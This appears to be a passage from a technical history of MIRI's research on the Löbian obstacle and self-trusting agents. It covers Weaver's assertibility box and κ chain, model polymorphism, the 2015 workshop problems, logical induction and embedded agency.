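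Dropping the "if C(t)" requires accepting that C(t) holds for every t. The existence of a *Mahlo cardinal*, a stronger assumption that set theorists commonly study, is enough to construct a model in which it does. Fallenstein and Kumar's automation for building the models took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script. They left the construction of a self-modifying system to future work. When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI's research, MIRI put forward this paper as one of its five most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. According to a comment from MIRI's side that Open Philanthropy published, MIRI chose it mainly for Kumar's work on the theorem prover.

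Model polymorphism avoids procrastination because t can be zero. If Safe(t, v) is replaced with "somebody presses the button on some day", the system's proof must cover t = 0. The system has no cardinal there to justify trusting a successor's proof, so it has to press the button itself.

Neither Fallenstein and Soares in 2014 nor Fallenstein and Kumar in 2015 listed Weaver among their references.

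### The falling parameter and Weaver's κ

Like model polymorphism, Weaver's chain of successors uses a number without a definite value that drops by one at each generation. Weaver's κ₁ counts boxes, so a parent can accept one more box than its successor, while t in model polymorphism counts cardinals, so a parent can assume one more cardinal than its successor.

In model polymorphism, t ranges over the ordinary whole numbers, so a proof about every t has to work for t = 0. Weaver's constants are not ordinary numbers and never reach zero, so no agent in his chain has to prove that the goal itself will be achieved. This is why the κ chain is open to procrastination and model polymorphism is not. Like Herreshoff's waterfall, the κ chain rests on axioms that are consistent but false of the ordinary numbers.

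Weaver's construction does have two advantages. It needs no large cardinals, and it doesn't restrict the goal, whereas model polymorphism requires the goal to become easier to guarantee with each step.

The two ideas appear to combine, although this sketch is neither Weaver's nor MIRI's. Suppose an agent that reasons in S□ installs v only if it has a proof that, for every t, Safe(t, v) holds under t boxes. By Theorem 3.1 that whole sentence is assertible, which puts a new box in front of it, and the law for "every" moves that box inside, giving Safe(t, v) under t + 1 boxes. Installing v uses up one update, so this is what the agent has to show about itself for t + 1. This step also relies on the fact that a mechanical check settles whether the agent would install v. The boxes replace the cardinals, and because t is an ordinary number, Theorem 3.2 applies. So if S is sound and arithmetic can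 express what counts as safe, then for each fixed t the agent really is safe for t updates.

### The box-ignoring system

In the summer of 2015 MIRI held a workshop on Vingean reflection. One participant summarised the discussions in a forum post, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, and said that none of the ideas were the author's own. By then MIRI had designs that overcame both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Nobody was satisfied with them, but it had become hard to say what was wrong, so the participants looked for harder tests, most of them about naturalistic trust.

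In the *notebook problem*, an AI has nearly run out of storage and starts writing its results in a notebook. It proves an important and difficult statement, A, and writes it down. When the question comes up again a week later, the AI sees A in the notebook and infers that it must have proved A, so A is provable. Because of Löb's theorem, it cannot go on to infer A itself. It might be able to trust its internal memory because its programmers told it to, but the notebook is just another object in the world.

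The post credits Weaver with the iterated-provability rule as a solution and calls an agent that follows it the *box-ignoring system*. The boxes stand for provability, and the post does not discuss assertibility. Reading the notebook adds a box, which doesn't change what the agent does. The post accepts that this solves the notebook problem "in some sense".

The solution depends on how the agent takes notes. If it writes down each sentence with all its boxes, it always knows how many there are, and rereading the note adds one. If it writes A when it has proved only that A is provable, or provably provable, then a week later it won't know how many boxes A should have, which is what Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had objected to in 2013. An agent controls its own notes, so it can easily avoid this. The same holds for Weaver's full system, in which Theorem 3.1 supplies the extra box.

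The *imitation problem* is harder. An agent faces a decision that would take a lot of computation, and it sees a copy of itself take action *a* in a situation that is the same in every relevant way. It can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions. The agent would save a lot of work by doing *a* as well.

The box-ignoring system cannot do this, because an agent watching the copy cannot tell how many boxes the copy's proof of safety had. The post leaves open whether there is "some clever fix". An agent can act if it knows an upper bound on the number of boxes, but a cap only lets it trust copies with a lower cap, not an exact copy. If both agents accept at most 100 boxes, the copy may have used all 100, and the observer has to add one, which exceeds its limit. The κ chain has the same defect. If the copy acts on κ₁ boxes, the observer gets κ₁ + 1, one more than it accepts.

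The post's third finding is that the box-ignoring system does not solve the original Löbian obstacle either. It gives no separate argument for this, but its reason for the imitation case also applies here. A parent that wants to approve a successor can prove that each of the successor's actions will have a proof of safety under some number of boxes, but again it does not know the number.

The post's verdict is correct about the iterated-provability rule but does not cover everything Weaver had proposed. He would not have disagreed about the rule, since he built the κ chain for this problem. In that chain, each agent knows how many boxes its successor requires, so the parent can approve the successor. The post counts Herreshoff's waterfall as a solution to the Löbian obstacle even though the waterfall procrastinates, and by that standard the κ chain is also a solution. Both fail the stricter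 standard that Fallenstein and Soares had set in 2014, under which a solution must not bring back procrastination. The κ chain also lacks a proof that its licences are safe.

### Should an agent copy its clone?

One commenter doubted that the imitation problem deserved a solution. Suppose Omega, the perfect predictor in many thought experiments about decisions, tells an agent that the agent is about to take action *a*. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that *a* is safe and takes it, but *a* could be anything. The commenter thought a good solution should ensure that some particular version of the agent has actually checked each decision, and for this reason considered model polymorphism to be on the right track. A similar intuition lies behind Fallenstein's parable of the thesis advisers.

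The post's author accepted the point and amended the problem. The agent now knows that its copy decides for itself instead of imitating another copy, or at least that the chain of imitation starts with a copy that decides for itself.

The amendment rules out Omega's trick, but it is not enough to make the box-ignoring system work. A copy that works alone may have found the full proof that *a* is safe too long to write out, and acted instead on a proof that *a* is provably safe. The agent therefore still does not know the number of boxes. If the agent also knows that its copy proved directly, with no boxes, that *a* is safe, then it needs only one box and can act.

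Model polymorphism fails the imitation problem for a different reason. An agent that uses it trusts copies of itself to be safe in future decisions, but not in the current one. In Fallenstein and Kumar's terms, the copy has proved that t cardinals guarantee safety for t steps. The observer needs t + 1 cardinals to trust that proof, but still gets a guarantee for only t steps. When an agent approves a successor, the update itself counts as the missing step. A copy that acts at the same moment doesn't add that step. A note from last week doesn't help either, because its guarantee started a week ago. By contrast, an agent in a waterfall could copy one of its own successors if the two were somehow present at the same time.

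### Trusting exactly oneself

The workshop's last test was the *AI suicide problem*. An agent with a strict safety requirement may be unable to prove that it will be safe in the future, and may therefore prefer to destroy itself. Agents in a waterfall avoid this by turning into a successor with the next theory, which can be a small change to their software. But such an agent wants to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code. To pass the test, an agent must be able to leave itself unchanged.

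Model polymorphism passes the test, but the waterfalls do not. Yudkowsky argued that model polymorphism passes only on a technicality, since the agent trusts its later self just because it is later. On this view, the agent still wants its successors to differ from it, but only in the way that time makes them differ. The post's author did not know how to state a stronger test that would capture this objection.

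The κ chain is in the same category as the waterfalls. M₁ can approve a successor that requires κ₂ boxes, but if it stays as it is, its later self will require κ₁, and M₁ would have to accept κ₁ + 1. M₁ therefore has to change, though only very slightly if Weaver is right that his agents are effectively equivalent.

Another forum post, *a simple model of the loebstacle*, shows that agents all reasoning in plain PA can sometimes trust one another without a falling quantity. Each agent may quit for a payoff of 0, explode for −10, or continue, which earns a small bonus plus whatever the next agent gets. Ideally they all continue. Each agent searches for a proof that an action yields at least a given payoff, starting with the highest payoffs, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

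If every agent first considers continuing, with a payoff low enough to be attainable, then they all continue. PA can show that if "all agents continue" is provable, then every agent's first search succeeds and all agents continue, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that all agents continue. But if the next agent first considers exploding, the current one may quit, because PA cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot rule out that the next agent will find a bogus proof in favour of exploding. The post concludes that this kind of reasoning is not a robust foundation for Vingean reflection, since the outcome can depend on the order in which the agents search.

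## From formal proof to logical uncertainty and embedded agency, 2014 to 2026

MIRI's researchers treated formal logic as a starting point and never expected real agents to work by proof alone. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that nearly all of a smarter-than-human agent's reasoning must be reasoning under logical uncertainty. They illustrated this with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly which machine is in the box and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows the result.

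Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the Löbian obstacle. According to the agenda, many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics. For example, a natural counterpart of the soundness scheme is "if I learn that tomorrow I will give a sentence a probability of at least 50%, I should give it at least 50% now." This principle fails for the sentence "tomorrow I will give this sentence a probability below 50%". An agent that learns it will give this sentence at least 50% tomorrow can conclude that the sentence is false and should give it probability 0 now, but the principle requires at least 50%.

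Malo (2016), reviewing 2015 for MIRI, reported that the institute had expected modest progress on both logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Progress was modest on Vingean reflection but sizable on logical uncertainty, mainly because MIRI split that problem in two. First, a reasoner's probabilities should respect known logical relations. If a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those outputs should add up to at most 1, even before anyone runs it. Second, the probabilities should follow observed patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner expects 8 and 3 equally often, even without a proof.

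MIRI had an algorithm for each half of the problem, but the two seemed incompatible. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) presented the one for logical relations. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) conceded that neither algorithm was particularly interesting on its own. Attempts to combine their advantages led to a much more general result, logical induction.

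Malo also described a debate inside MIRI about whether anything better than Fallenstein and Kumar's work on model polymorphism was likely without a full theory of logical uncertainty. This is a plausible reason for the change in emphasis. Malo's account of the research doesn't mention Weaver's proposal, and neither do the agenda's sections on logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. The 2015 workshop's verdict on the box-ignoring system cannot have started the change either, because MIRI had already announced that change in its agenda.

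### A market in sentences

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each sentence of arithmetic has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts its prices, traders buy and sell at those prices, and a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. A computer can write out each trader's strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of n steps.

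A trader's performance is measured by the value of its holdings in every "plausible world", meaning any assignment of true and false that propositional logic does not rule out given the theorems listed so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

The plausible worlds matter for sentences that nobody can prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of its field and points out that if a market paid only on proof, its prices would measure provability. With plausible worlds, the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1 in the limit, even if neither has a proof.

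Suppose an efficient program names one theorem per day, and the day's theorem repeatedly sells for less than 90 cents. A trader can buy a share, wait for the prover to reach the theorem, collect the dollar, and repeat. It holds at most one share at a time and makes at least 10 cents on each, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its price for each theorem on the day the program names it must approach $1 as the days go on, even if the proofs take vastly longer to find.

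"Logical Induction" proves that such a reasoner exists by giving an algorithm for one. The main difficulty is that prices and trades depend on each other. Each trader's orders must therefore vary continuously with the prices, so that a small change in price never causes an abrupt switch from buying to selling. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there are prices at which the day's trades make no profit in any world, and the algorithm searches for a close approximation to them.

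Continuity also lets a logical inductor handle liar sentences. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly lower, a share would be worth a dollar and traders would buy it. If the price were clearly higher, the share would be worthless and they would sell. The price therefore converges to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will land on. The logical inductor avoids the paradox by giving the sentence a price near 80 cents, whereas Weaver's agent leaves open whether its own liar sentence is assertible.

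### What self-trust adds, and what it leaves out

A logical inductor that reasons about PA comes to trust PA in a limited sense. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that PA proves no contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. But the inductor's probability for the unrestricted sentence "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes that sentence.

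The *self-trust theorem* concerns the reasoner's own later beliefs. Let φₙ be a sentence that an efficient program names on day n, let f(n) be a later day, and let pₙ be a threshold. Let Iₙ be a dial that reads 0 if the probability of φₙ on day f(n) is at or below pₙ, reads 1 if it is clearly above, and turns smoothly in between. Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and Eₙ for the reasoner's expectation on day n. Then

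Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Iₙ] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Iₙ],

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing by Eₙ[Iₙ] gives the rough meaning: if the reasoner asks how likely φ is, given that it will later put φ above 95%, the answer is at least about 95%. This holds even if it now thinks φ unlikely.

The condition on the later probability has to take effect gradually, without a sharp cutoff, because of sentences like the one about tomorrow's probability. The reasoner correctly considers that sentence almost certainly false given that the later probability will be exactly 50%, but assigns it a probability of roughly 50% given only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50%.

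A proof-based agent has nothing like this. In a waterfall of theories, or under model polymorphism, each act of trust uses something up. A logical inductor keeps the same algorithm and axioms and still defers to its later self. The theorem may also help with naturalistic trust, although Garrabrant and colleagues do not draw this inference. The prices are outputs of a known program, so a second machine that runs it on the same theorems will print the same prices, and a price of 97% carries no hidden count of boxes.

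However, the guarantee is much weaker than it sounds for an agent that has to act. It holds only in the limit, for sequences of sentences, and there is no computable bound on how long convergence takes. An agent considering a single irreversible rewrite therefore gets no assurance about that rewrite. The theorem is also an inequality between two products, and if the reasoner becomes almost sure that its later self will not be confident of φ, both products shrink towards zero and the inequality becomes uninformative. This can happen in rare cases, where misplaced trust might be most dangerous.

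Trusting a successor's beliefs is also different from trusting its choices. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is impractical and is not designed to make decisions. Nobody can direct it to focus on one question, such as whether a particular rewrite is safe. It is also not guaranteed to give sensible answers about contradictory situations. An agent needs such answers when it considers what would happen if it did something it can prove it will not do.

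### Reviewers ask whether the problem matters

In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI had chosen, four on logical uncertainty and one, Fallenstein and Kumar's, on reflection. Technical advisers and eight outside academics assessed the work, and Daniel Dewey, who ran the grantmaker's programme on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks compared with other research it might fund. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

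They compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, the work closest to Weaver's problem, was the notable exception. Its reviewer found it technically impressive, but this did not settle whether the problem mattered. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered.

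One of the technical advisers thought that probabilistic reasoners would probably avoid these problems entirely if they judged their own reliability from the kinds of evidence that people use. Soares mostly agreed, since people more or less trust themselves. He objected to a different argument, that the problem disappears because real agents will use heuristics. He replied that a heuristic that approximates something that doesn't work probably won't work very well either.

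Another reviewer suggested two easier ways out. An agent could add enough reflection axioms to approve its successors down to some finite depth, or it could be modular and improve only certain parts of itself. These resemble Weaver's chain that starts with nine boxes and his suggestion of putting some of an agent's code off limits. Soares answered that MIRI had tried a modular approach and it had not helped. He said finite approaches helped "in a sense", but MIRI had no actual arithmetical agents that needed a lot of self-trust. It was studying the obstacle as a symptom, hoping to find out what was wrong with existing models of reasoning. Soares was not discussing Weaver, but his answer shows why a way to act without the soundness scheme could work and still hold little interest for MIRI, since it would treat only the symptom.

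Meanwhile, in May 2016, MIRI had announced a second agenda on systems descended from present-day machine learning, which it planned to pursue alongside the older work.

### Trust as part of embedded agency

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) reorganizes the older agenda around the single difficulty that a real agent is part of the world it is trying to change. Their example, Emmy, is smaller than her environment and made of the same stuff. They sort the resulting problems into decision theory, world-models, "robust delegation" and the alignment of an agent's own subsystems. Logical uncertainty falls under world-models, and self-trust under robust delegation, where an agent has to make a more intelligent successor that will reliably serve its goals.

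"Embedded Agency" argues that for an embedded agent, a future self is just another part of the environment, and building a successor is not deeply different from keeping one's own goals the same over time. This bears on Yudkowsky's complaint that under model polymorphism an agent trusts a later self merely because it is later, since being later should not earn trust if a future self has no special status.

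Like Fallenstein and Soares in 2014, Demski and Garrabrant say that any solution must avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. They also note that the results so far cover only limited decision procedures, such as satisficers, which accept any outcome above a threshold.

They show that Löb's theorem can damage an agent's choices even when no successor is involved. In their example, an agent that wants only money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for proofs about the outcome of each choice, and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. Let P be "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

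1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the $10 and a conditional with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves P.
4. The agent takes the $5.

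The box rule would not help here, because it lets an agent act on something slightly weaker than a proof, and this agent has a complete proof of a true but useless sentence.

Neither *Logical Induction* nor *Embedded Agency* lists Weaver among its references, although both cite earlier MIRI work on self-reference.

### Research on the obstacle since 2024

Researchers have continued to work on and refer to the obstacle itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport returned to tiling in 2025, and the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft in its references. In *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the obstacle rules out full certification of a successor, so the paper replaces it with approximate trust over a bounded period.

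Löb's theorem has also been used to show that programs can cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that can read each other's code. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will. When it plays against a copy of itself, each program's cooperation depends on a proof of the other's, which looks circular. But a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the proof exists once the search limit is high enough. Both programs then cooperate, benefiting from the same self-fulfilling reasoning that costs the other agent $5.

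*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) is the closest of these works to Weaver's concerns. It traces the problem Löb's theorem poses for reflective agents to three rules that standard logics of knowledge and belief share. For belief, the rules are that an agent believes whatever follows by modus ponens from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes every theorem. With self-referential sentences, these rules yield Löb's theorem. Adding an axiom that whatever is known is true, or that no agent believes a contradiction, then makes the logic inconsistent. The paper proposes two new logics that avoid this.

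Weaver's box obeys all three rules. The first is the box axiom for conditionals, and the other two follow from capture. The usual proof of Löb's theorem does not need excluded middle, so it also works for assertibility, and S□ can prove "if A is assertible, then A" only when it can already prove A. Weaver's system therefore cannot accept either of the additions that make the standard logics inconsistent, which are release and the statement that 0 = 1 is not assertible.

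### Weaver's system of 2025

Weaver kept working on assertibility, and his October 2025 paper presents a small system, ATM, whose sentences can refer to their own assertibility, truth and meaningfulness. The system includes release as the rule of deduction he had left out in 2013. The rule is weaker than the axiom because it applies only to what the system has proved, not to suppositions. He says he uses the rule only for cosmetic purposes.

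His consistency proof has the same structure as the proof of Theorem 3.2. It builds a collection of sentences in levels, starting from 0 = 1. Whenever a sentence enters at one level, the claim that it is assertible enters at the next, so release never leads from outside the collection into it. Therefore 0 = 1 is not a theorem of ATM, although ATM does prove that 0 = 1 is not *not* assertible.

ATM has no quantifiers or arithmetic, so it cannot describe proofs, and an agent could not use it to reason about a theorem prover. The paper cites Michael Dummett, Saul Kripke and Weaver's book *Truth and Assertibility* (2015), but not MIRI or Weaver's 2013 paper, and it does not discuss agents.

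Its awkward theorem still matters for them because the 2013 axioms have the same consequence. The following derivation adapts the 2025 argument to S□, using the liar sentence L, "L is not assertible".

1. By capture, L contradicts itself, so S□ proves not-L.
2. Given what L means, not-L amounts to "L is not not assertible".
3. By capture, not-L is assertible. If L were assertible as well, the two would together make 0 = 1 assertible.
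4. So if 0 = 1 were not assertible, L would not be assertible either, which contradicts line 2. Hence 0 = 1 is not not assertible.

Since everything follows from 0 = 1, S□ also proves of every sentence A that A is not not assertible. A box-rule agent can therefore prove that the licence for each action on its list is not not assertible, including the licence to launch a spaceship that will blow up. If S□ is consistent, the agent can never prove that any licence is *not* assertible. An agent that reasons in PA has a milder version of this problem. PA cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable, but S□ goes further and refutes every claim that a sentence is not assertible.

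The agent still does not act on these results, because the two negations do not cancel in its intuitionistic logic. But if someone built the agent on an ordinary classical theorem prover, the negations would cancel and the design would permit every action. Weaver's design therefore needs intuitionistic logic to be safe.

Adding the 2025 release rule to S□ would let an agent that had proved □A infer A, but it would not make the box rule unnecessary. Each use of release adds a box to what the proof actually guarantees, so if a prover displays A without showing how many times it used release, the number of boxes is hidden again.
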